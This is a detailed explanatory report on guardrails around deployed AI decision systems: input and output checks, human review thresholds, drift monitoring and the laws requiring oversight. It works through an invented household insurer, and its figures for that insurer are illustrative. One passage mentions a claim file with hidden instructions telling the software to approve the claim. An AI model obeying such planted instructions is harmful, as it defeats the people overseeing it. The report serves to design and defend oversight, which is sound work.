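# Guardrails for AI decisions: input checks, output checks, human review thresholds and drift monitoring

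## The four kinds of guardrail and the failures they address

AI guardrails are controls that an organisation places around an AI model in use to block, correct or escalate bad cases before they do harm, or to detect them afterwards. Insurers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers need them wherever a model decides claims, payments, diagnoses or product releases, because nobody watches each decision as it happens.

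Guardrails fall into four kinds. An input check tests a case before the model decides it. An output check tests the model's answer or proposed action before it takes effect. Human review puts a single case in front of a person who can still change the result. Drift monitoring follows many cases over weeks and months to detect whether the inputs, or how they relate to the right answer, have changed since the organisation tested the model. Many organisations combine several of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls this defence-in-depth, meaning the use of several independent safeguards so that others remain when one fails.

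### One claim from arrival to outcome

An insurer might use a model to decide household claims. A customer sends a form, photographs of a wet kitchen floor and a plumber's invoice for 480 euros.

The input check comes first and can return a form that lacks a policy number, or hold a file in which someone has hidden instructions for the software to approve the claim. It can also set aside a claim that resembles none of the cases in the model's training data. Unfamiliar inputs are a problem because a model will usually produce an answer for them anyway. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The training data underrepresented such light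 and obstacles.

Next the model reads the claim and returns p, the probability that the claim is invalid. Suppose p is 0.03 and the software proposes to pay.

An output check then compares the proposal with rules. It can check that the payment is within the policy's limit and, if a language model drafted the letter to the customer, that every clause the letter cites exists in the contract. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) says a rule suits a check at the moment of action when software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule is clear-cut, and correction afterwards would come too late. Koch's example is a purchasing agent, a language model that can draft orders. The rule that only approved vendors may receive orders meets these conditions, as does requiring human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros (an illustrative figure). A requirement that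 the ranking of suppliers stay fair and contestable does not, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, audits and people. Koch offers no experiment to support the method, but it carries over easily to claims. An output check can enforce the policy's payment limit but not a requirement to treat the customer fairly.

Some claims go to a human reviewer before the insurer pays anything. This may be because p is too high for automatic payment, or because the law or the insurer's own policy requires a person to make that kind of decision whatever the model's score. The reviewer can ring the plumber, ask for more photographs and overrule the proposal.

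Our claim, at 0.03, skips that step and the insurer pays it. The remaining guardrail is monitoring. Each month the insurer compares the incoming claims and their scores with those of earlier months, and has people check an audit sample, which is a random selection of automatically decided cases. If a new style of fake invoice has started to circulate, the model may keep giving low values of p to claims even as more and more of them are invalid, which nobody could detect from the kitchen claim alone.

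*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. Real-time oversight can halt, modify or override a single output before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, for example, a designer watches for drift over many tasks and eventually retrains the model.

### What each control misses

A good input filter is not enough by itself, though relying on one would be simpler. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains why. It surveys models that can abstain from a prediction and distinguishes two reasons for abstaining.

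One problem is novelty, when a case looks too different from the training data. A separate filter can detect this without any information about the model, since it only has to compare the new case with the training data.

The other is ambiguity, where the case looks familiar but the available facts do not settle the answer, or the type of model is too simple to capture the real pattern. More training data does not fix either problem. If the claim form never records the pipe's age, a million more claims without it won't help. A filter before the model is poorly suited to finding ambiguous cases, because it would have to reproduce the model's behaviour without access to the model. A threshold on the model's own score works better, but it is only as good as the score. So the insurer needs a check before the model for unfamiliar claims and another after it for ambiguous ones.

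The table pairs each control with the failure it addresses and with one that it lets through.

| Control | When it acts | Failure it addresses | A failure it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Before the model decides | A malformed, hostile or unfamiliar input | A complete, ordinary-looking claim whose facts point both ways: the pipe may have burst, or leaked for years |
| Output check | After the model, before the effect | An answer that breaks a rule or lacks support | A payment within every limit, for damage that never happened |
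| Human review | Before the effect, on the cases that reach a person | A plausible error on a hard or high-stakes case | A false claim with a p of 0.01, which never reaches a reviewer |
| Drift monitoring | After the effect, over many cases | Gradual decay that no single case reveals | One wrong refusal in an otherwise normal month |

A single case can get past several guardrails. A well-forged invoice for a common repair resembles the training data, gets a low p and breaks no payment rule, so it is never sent to a reviewer. The audit sample is then the insurer's best chance of finding it, but only if the auditor makes a check that the software did not, such as telephoning the plumber. This is why the word "independent" matters in the definition of defence-in-depth.

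The evidence for these layers also comes mostly from trying them out. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a common industrial pattern of input moderation, output monitoring and continuous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system). It concludes that such guardrails detect and mitigate problems but rarely guarantee safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls input and output filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks defeat them. It says human oversight is limited by how quickly people can decide and by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it.

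### Narrow and broad uses of the word

Much writing on guardrails covers only the filters around large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes the model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to act on the risks in them. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines it more narrowly still, as a function G that runs after the model M has responded to a prompt x, so that the user receives G(M(x)) instead of M(x). A policy marks each response as acceptable or not.

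Dong and colleagues leave accuracy out of their list of requirements because it is arguably the model's responsibility and not the guardrail's. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, but it leaves out most of what matters for an insurer, where the typical bad outcome is a polite, well-formed, wrong decision. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski criticize this gap, noting that misleading financial advice or a discriminatory decision can pass a filter without containing a banned word. All three work for an AI governance company, and their conclusion depends on the narrow definition of a guardrail. Other writers count some of the measures they recommend in addition to guardrails, especially monitoring, as guardrails themselves.

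*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes human oversight and anomaly detection among the runtime controls it calls guardrails. Pozo Ramos's glossary entry for programmers, *guardrails*, lists approval prompts and monitoring alongside input filters. Software vendors use the word in both a narrow and a broad sense. Orca Security mostly uses it for checks on prompts, responses and actions, but also applies it to a fraud-scoring model, where the controls are permitted input ranges, bounds on the score and a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person. Such a model produces no free text for a content filter to check.

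Koch's usage lies in between. In that paper, a runtime guardrail allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action while the system runs. This includes the approval step, but audits and drift monitoring belong to a separate layer called assurance. The widest usage comes from policy. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) has ten "guardrails", including duties of transparency and accountability along the supply chain. In October 2025, the government published simpler guidance built around six practices.

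From here on, "guardrail" has the broad sense of any control around a deployed model that blocks, corrects, escalates or flags a case. This includes drift monitoring but excludes organisational duties and model training. It makes more sense to plan the four controls together, although Koch reasonably keeps monitoring separate because it doesn't stop payments. An insurer that budgets for the other three and treats monitoring as paperwork will run its thresholds on old assumptions.

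### Approval, supervision and checking afterwards

People often describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human can do. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose classifying these systems by the human's causal role. They distinguish systems that cannot issue a decision until a person contributes from those that act by default but allow a person to step in.

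The insurer has a gate if every payment needs a clerk's signature, even if signing has become routine. It has a switch if payments go out at six each evening unless a supervisor holds them first. The two can look alike on an organisation chart, but no payments go out when the clerk is ill, while all of them go out when the supervisor is.

An auditor who reads last month's payments is too late to stop them, but her findings can affect later claims by leading the insurer to retrain the model or move a threshold. Baum and Laux point out that elapsed time does not separate her case from the others. Someone who reads a weekly batch before release can still stop a payment, but a check one minute after an irreversible transfer is too late. They also recognise a role for people who set limits in advance. Whoever chooses the insurer's threshold has this role, and influences thousands of claims without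 seeing any of them.

In this report, human review covers the gate and also the veto, provided a person actually examines the case before the output takes effect. Audit samples belong to monitoring. According to the EDPS, oversight can matter most before an output takes effect, because the operator can still prevent the harm.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weaknesses of three forms of human oversight. Approving each decision is the strongest form but also the slowest, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp decisions as volume rises. Supervision keeps most of the speed but relies on vigilance, which fades, as Parasuraman and Riley showed in 1997. It also requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Reviewing overall performance works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the three according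 to the stakes, with approval reserved for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

That advice depends on the right cases reaching a person. According to the EDPS, it is a mistake to assume that systems will hand over atypical cases on their own. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way to escalate the case. The EDPS's example of good design is a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. Somebody had to decide that this conflict was worth an official's time, and for a model that produces scores, that decision means setting a threshold.

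### Measuring a check's errors

A check's miss rate is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good cases it stops.

Suppose 200 of the insurer's 10,000 claims in some month carry a forged invoice. An input check stops 150 of these, along with 98 of the 9,800 genuine claims. The miss rate is 50/200, or 25%, and the false alarm rate is 98/9,800, or 1%. Even with a false alarm rate this low, about two in five of the 248 stopped claims are genuine, because genuine claims are so much more common.

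Adding an output check that misses 20% of forged claims lowers the combined miss rate to 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%, or 10 claims, if its errors are independent of the input check's. If both checks look for the same signs of forgery, they may miss the same claims. In the worst case, 40 get through, as many as with the output check alone. Multiplying the miss rates assumes independence, which should be tested on real cases.

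A better check can bring both rates to zero for some rules, such as a payment limit, which takes only simple arithmetic to check. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem rules out a general promise of perfection but, as the paper notes, does not show how often errors occur in practice. For the insurer, I expect this limit to matter less than fake invoices, which can lead to a wrong decision even when the rule is decidable.

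### The insurer's figures

The insurer and all its numbers are invented, and the later calculations use them. The insurer decides 10,000 claims a month. For each claim, the model gives p, the probability that the claim is invalid.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Paying an invalid claim (wrong payment) | 500 euros |
| Refusing a valid claim (wrong refusal) | 2,000 euros |
| One human review | 25 euros and 8 minutes |
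| Reviewer time available | 240 hours a month |
| Claims with p under 0.05 | 50%, or 5,000 a month |
| Claims with p between 0.05 and 0.22 | 30%, or 3,000 a month |
| Claims with p above 0.22 | 20%, or 2,000 a month |

A wrong refusal costs four times as much as a wrong payment, counting the complaint, the legal expense and the lost customer.

A confidence score expresses how likely an output is to be right. Here, p measures the chance that something is wrong with a claim, so when the software proposes to pay, its confidence is 1 − p. A claim with a p of 0.03 has a confidence of 0.97. The review threshold is the score at which a person takes over the decision from the software. In the simplest arrangement, the insurer automatically pays claims whose p is below the threshold and sends those above it to a reviewer.

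Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides automatically. The insurer's coverage is 50% with a threshold of 0.05 and 80% with a threshold of 0.22. Selective risk is the error rate among those automatic decisions. At a threshold of 0.05, it should stay below 5% if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 3% of the claims scored 0.03 turn out to be invalid. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a model can nearly always improve its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases, but that a model that answers almost nothing has no practical use.

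Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* gives a real example of coverage of about half: fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025. A heavily automated process can also have zero coverage in this sense. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, in which seven AI agents handle steps from checking policy coverage to fraud detection, and a person makes the final decision on every payout.

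The hypothetical insurer does not have enough staff to copy that arrangement. Its staff have 240 hours a month for reviews, which is enough for 1,800 reviews at 8 minutes each, or 18% of its claims.

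## Which decisions must reach a person whatever the model's score

The insurer first has to set aside the decisions that the law or its own policy assigns to a person whatever the model's score. It can then choose a review threshold for the rest.

Working out which decisions those are takes some care, because laws and guidance use phrases like "human oversight" for four duties that differ a great deal in cost:

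- Review before the effect: a person examines every case of a certain kind before the decision takes effect.
- Review on request: the software may decide, but the customer can then have a person look again.
- Capacity to oversee and stop: somebody must be able to understand the system, overrule it and switch it off, without necessarily reading each case.
- Monitoring: the organisation follows results over many cases.

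Suppose software refused 1,000 of the insurer's claims in a month. Reviewing all of them first, at 8 minutes each, would take 133 hours, more than half of the reviewers' time. If one customer in twenty asked for a second look, review on request would take under seven hours. An insurer that confuses the two duties will either do about 127 hours of review the law does not require or break the law by waiting for customers to ask.

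### Decisions that software may not make alone

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, is an unusually clear rule requiring human review before a decision takes effect. It covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may do so. The prohibition applies whatever the software's confidence level, but it does not mention approvals.

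Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is a narrower rule of this type. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies much more broadly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing to pay for a ruined kitchen probably qualifies. A human must take part in such a decision unless the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person affected, a law authorises it, or that person has explicitly consented.

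Having a clerk press the final button may not keep an organisation clear of Article 22, following a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and the lender made the decision, but the German court that referred the case said a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack protection, because the bureau would claim to have decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

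The ruling concerns a score that one company sends to another, so it does not directly settle the case of an insurer that runs its own model. It also does not specify how often a lender must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. But the reasoning is awkward for any organisation whose reviewers nearly always agree with the model. If clerks refuse 99 of every 100 claims that p marks as invalid, the insurer may struggle to show that the clerks decided them. The model may be right that often, but the insurer could prove this only with records of what each clerk checked.

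### A second look on request

When Article 22 permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

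The UK relies more on review after the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows significant decisions without human involvement, but restricts those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and offer human intervention. A British household insurer could therefore refuse claims automatically if it provided these safeguards, whereas in France it would first have to qualify for one of the three exceptions.

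California's regulations on automated decision-making technology are similar. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not household insurance claims. A business must generally let people opt out of the technology unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

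The weakness of all these arrangements is that some people never ask. Crick (2026) notes in *Human rights in the loop* that people may not know AI influenced a decision about them, and that a general explanation of the system may not help them understand their own case. A customer who reads that her burst pipe was a slow leak may believe it and not ask.

### What counts as a person deciding

These rules would be easy to evade if any click by an employee counted as human involvement. The test in the UK Act is therefore whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, gave more detail in its earlier guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must actively check the recommendation, weigh it against the other available facts,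 and have the authority and competence to go against it. California's regulations set nearly the same test. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed human review in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, its report of 14 September 2026. According to Crick, the committee considers the "mere presence" of a human in the loop insufficient. It expects reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises a UK government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need real permission to disagree and enough time to do so. The committee can only recommend changes to the government, so its report does not change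 the 2025 Act.

An insurer can apply these tests to the screen its clerks use. A clerk who sees only p and two buttons has nothing to weigh p against. She can at least reach her own view if she also sees the photographs, the invoice and the policy, and has 8 minutes and the authority to pay the claim. The law mostly rests on the assumption that people in her position will then catch the model's errors, which experiments can test.

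### Being able to overrule and stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override any output and to stop the system. The Act mostly does not require a person to approve every high-risk decision, although people often read it that way.

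Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation using the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Apart from the biometric rule, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to review each case. A supervisor who understands a credit model and can halt a run of strange refusals may fit Article 14's description of oversight better than a clerk who signs every refusal.

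The EU AI Act describes the human overseer's qualities but leaves the appointment to the organisation. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody specifies who this person is or how to enforce the requirement. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

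The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Annex III includes credit scoring and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but it does not mention household claims. The invented insurer therefore probably has no duties under Articles 14 and 26, though the GDPR still applies to it.

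### Monitoring without a duty to review

The main guidance for US banks concerns the model rather than the individual customer's case. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other banking agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had been the standard reference since 2011.

SR 26-2 describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. A related exercise, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the results persistently fall outside the bank's performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. An insurer's outcomes analysis would compare p with the share of claims that later turned out to be invalid.

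The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Its scope excludes many of the tools now used around an automated decision. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, adding only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools. They also left out simple arithmetic and fixed rules. If a bank ran the insurer's claims process, the model that produces p would be in scope, but the rule that checks the payment limit and the language model that drafts the letter would not. The gap for newer AI may narrow, because the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including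 generative and agentic systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates US national banks.

### One draft that covers thresholds, review and drift

Europe's draft rules for AI in medicines manufacturing connect these subjects more directly. The European Commission developed them with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates, as an annex to the standards for good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that sorts filled vials into "accept" and "reject" would be a typical case. Five clauses matter for such a system:

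- Clause 3.3 applies if the model only advises a human operator and the manufacturer has tested it less for that reason. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility. The manufacturer should also monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task.
- Clause 9.2 requires an appropriate threshold, so that the model classifies a vial only when it is suitable to do so. If the confidence score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided".
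- Clause 10.3 requires regular monitoring of the model's performance, to detect, for instance, that the lamp above the vials has dimmed.
- Clause 10.4 requires monitoring of the inputs, with defined metrics for drift. This could reveal that vials from a new supplier have thicker glass than any in the test data.
- Clause 10.5 returns to the operator in clause 3.3 and requires records of the reviews. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer tested the model, a person may have to review or test every output.

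Clause 9.2 only requires manufacturers to consider an undecided flag, although Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes thresholds that "force" one. The clause also doesn't specify where an undecided vial goes. Sending it to an inspector is the obvious choice, but a manufacturer could also discard it or run it past the camera again.

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 allow a manufacturer to replace some testing of the model with more human review. The consultant Sachin Bhandari argues in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that the human review is the harder part, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

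Bhandari also describes a client whose model rated the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures). The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one packaging site had never scored above medium. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", so it had underrated some high-risk events. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the same thing could easily happen elsewhere. Clauses 10.3 and 10.4 are therefore still needed even when people review every output.

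### The dispute over generative models

The draft annex applies only to models that do not learn during use and that give the same output for the same input. It states that manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use them in less critical work if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Many objected to excluding a whole type of technology. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) asked Brendan Cuddy, chair of the inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), about the issue. Cuddy said the drafters had to decide whether the rule could depend on a model's impact on product quality and patients instead of on whether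 its output is deterministic.

EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with a public day for experts and a closed day for the drafters. In its *Good manufacturing practice* workshop notice, EMA asked how reliably guardrails can detect fabricated data and what form of human oversight is still necessary when they are in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. If there are, they would form another category of decisions that a person must make whatever the model's score, and the software could not even advise on them.

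Drapeau gives a good technical reason for caution. A language model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, not whether a statement is true, so a fluent falsehood can score highly and never trigger the "undecided" result. Yet Drapeau doubts that the exclusion will survive and doesn't regard variable output as a reason for it, since drug makers already manage variable people through training, procedures and named responsibility. In Drapeau's proposal, the final control is a qualified person at the point of decision. Drapeau concedes that this person has to find errors without a reliable trace of how the model produced its answer, and that automation bias makes the job harder. That seems to me a serious problem, because the proposal depends so heavily on the reviewer.

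As of 4 November 2026, the annex was still a draft, and the exclusion remained the published position. EMA expected to finish the annex by the end of the year.

### What the absence of a number leaves open

None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for a model's score. Their numbers apply to other requirements, such as having two people verify a biometric match or keeping logs for six months.

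| Text | Main duty | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review before the effect, with exceptions; review on request under the contract and consent exceptions | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Capacity to oversee and stop; monitoring | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Review on request | In force |
| California regulations on automated decisions | Opt-out, or review on request | In force; existing users must comply by January 2027 |
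| California SB 1120 | Review before the effect, for adverse decisions | In force |
| PIC/S draft Annex 22 | Threshold, monitoring and, in some cases, review of every output | Draft |
| Federal Reserve SR 26-2 | Monitoring | In effect but not enforceable |

There are good reasons not to prescribe a single review threshold. The meaning of a 0.95 score depends on how well the model is calibrated, and missing a crack in a vial is a more serious error than overpaying a plumber. The Federal Reserve similarly notes about its own guidance that a practice that works at one bank may fail at another.

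The organisation then has to produce the number and defend it. Draft Annex 22 requires an expert in the process to approve the acceptance criteria before testing begins, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The insurer could adopt the same rule, but it would need to know how often its clerks wrongly paid or refused claims before it introduced the model. Drapeau believes that most organisations have never measured this for the human work they automate.

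### Mandatory review and its critics

Mandatory review guards against confident mistakes, which a threshold does not catch. If the model gives a valid claim a p of 0.99, a person still reads the file before the customer receives a refusal.

Such a rule also makes someone accountable. Drapeau cites an April 2026 warning letter in which the US Food and Drug Administration criticised a drug manufacturer for using AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The agency relied on an existing regulation about the quality unit's duties and needed no new rule for AI.

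Several financial regulators were nonetheless sceptical of relying on human review in 2026. In May, Alexander (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, put more weight on overall accountability. At a European Central Bank forum in Sintra at the end of June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubted that firms could realistically rely on a person for every action of an AI agent (Seers, 2026). She also said that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents. Part of her concern was the pace of progress. She noted that the length of software task the latest models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024 (Breeden, 2026).

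Firms had already raised the issue at roundtables in February, and the Bank of England's (2026) summary records the view that agentic AI challenges the idea of a human in the loop. Some members of the Bank's AI consortium also expected the practice to come under strain (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Firms have an interest in this conclusion because they pay for review, but that doesn't make it wrong. Ben Green's academic criticism goes further. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued in 2022 that people often cannot do what such policies expect of them. According to Crick's summary, Green worries that the policies may then give false reassurance about flawed systems.

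Breeden's remark concerned every action of an agent, in areas such as payments and trading where software acts quickly and often. Even in finance, most agents do not yet work that way. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. That month, the FCA's chief data officer still called for human oversight and for senior managers to take personal responsibility for AI systems.

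The doubts about human review are therefore a good argument against requiring it for every decision, but a weak one against requiring it for a small class of serious decisions that can wait a day, such as refusing a household claim. That class does not include approving each of an agent's several hundred small payments an hour.

### The insurer's rule on refusals

The insurer adopts one policy before it sets any threshold: software may pay a claim, but a person decides every refusal.

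This policy goes further than the law clearly requires. The insurer could argue that automated refusals are necessary for its contracts and offer a second review to customers who complain, but that argument would be awkward for a company that already employs people to decide claims. The policy also makes financial sense, because wrong refusals cost the insurer more than wrong approvals. The customer is the first to suffer from a wrong refusal, with a wet kitchen and a plumber to pay.

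The policy needs to define what counts as a refusal. Paying 300 euros on a claim for 480 refuses the other 180, so a person decides that too. Returning a form because it lacks a policy number is not a refusal, as long as the customer can send it again. A claim that an input check holds indefinitely is effectively refused, which is presumably why California's medical law covers delay as well as denial. The insurer therefore sets a deadline after which a held claim goes to a reviewer. Reviewers see the whole file, can pay without asking a supervisor, and record what they checked beyond the score.

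Under these rules, the software can only pay a claim or pass it to a reviewer. It cannot refuse a claim, even one with a p of 0.99, so the insurer needs only one threshold. If more claims score above it than the 1,800 its staff can review in a month, the insurer can hire reviewers, keep customers waiting, or raise the threshold and pay more claims without review.

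## Checking inputs before the model decides

Before the insurer's model scores a claim, the software can test whether the model should score it at all. The tests that need the least computation should run first, because a claim that fails one can skip the rest. Checking dates takes almost no computation, while checking for hidden instructions requires a second model.

### Rules that someone can write down

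The simplest rules check format and range. The photograph has to open, the date has to exist and the amount has to be a positive number. If the software drops the comma in the plumber's "480,00" and reads 48,000 euros, a limit of 20,000 euros on repair invoices would catch the error, but it would also stop a genuine claim for a flooded ground floor. A claim with a negative amount can go straight back to the customer because the amount is impossible, but a person should look at a very large amount because it could be correct.

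The next check is for missing fields. Some software fills a blank with zero or an average, and the model then scores the claim using a value that nobody entered. Contradictions are slightly harder to find because the software has to compare fields. For example, a repair invoice might be dated before the leak.

The insurer also needs permission to use the data. A customer might attach a doctor's letter to explain that she was in hospital when the pipe burst. The GDPR gives health data extra protection and restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. The simplest control is a list of the fields the model may receive, with the purpose and legal basis for each. The software withholds everything else, including the doctor's letter.

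Input checks can also test whether a case falls within the model's intended use. The PIC/S draft annex on medicines manufacturing asks for a full description of the inputs a model should receive, including rare variations, known limitations and inputs likely to be wrong or biased. Where it makes sense, the manufacturer divides these inputs into subgroups, such as sites or types of equipment, and tests the model on all of them. An insurer could turn such a description into rules that accept only water damage claims for private homes, with invoices in languages it has tested. If the test data contained no holiday homes, claims for them would go to a person until someone tests the model on such claims.

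Some rules, such as "the photograph must be clear enough to judge", are easy to state but hard to automate. Clinics have tried this one with software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, the software found no image too poor to use, while human controllers judged 68 (18.6%) ungradable. The software missed five of 19 cases of the disease, and excluding the ungradable images would have removed two of those five. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders called 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and the software flagged only four of them.

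Software can also be too strict about image quality. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review, cites a study in which the software classed 36% of images as ungradable, while the ophthalmologist classed 16% that way. An organisation therefore has to test a quality check against human judgement before relying on it.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a claim is

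A claim can satisfy every rule and still be unlike anything in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to measure this. It expresses how far a case lies from the average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies and how the features move together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the claim's features, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variation of each feature and of each pair. The test has four steps:

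1. Choose the features and calculate μ and Σ from the training data.
2. Calculate d² for every training claim.
3. Sort the results and take the value that 95% of them fall below. This is the cutoff.
4. Calculate d² for each new claim, and send the claim to a fallback if the result exceeds the cutoff.

Suppose the insurer uses two features. Plumbers' invoices average 500 euros with a standard deviation of 200, and the work averages 4 hours with a standard deviation of 2. Longer jobs cost more, so the two have a correlation, ρ, of 0.8. If z₁ and z₂ are the distances from each average in standard deviations, the formula becomes:

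d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both features follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution together, 95% of claims have a d² below 5.99.

| Claim | Invoice | Hours | z₁ | z₂ | d² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen floor | 480 euros | 4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | Model decides |
| Long repair | 900 euros | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | Model decides |
| Short, expensive visit | 900 euros | 2 | 2 | −1 | 22.8 | Fallback |

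For the last claim, the sum is (4 + 3.2 + 1) / 0.36, or about 22.8. Separate range rules would pass both 900 euros and two hours because neither is unusual alone, but the combination is very unusual.

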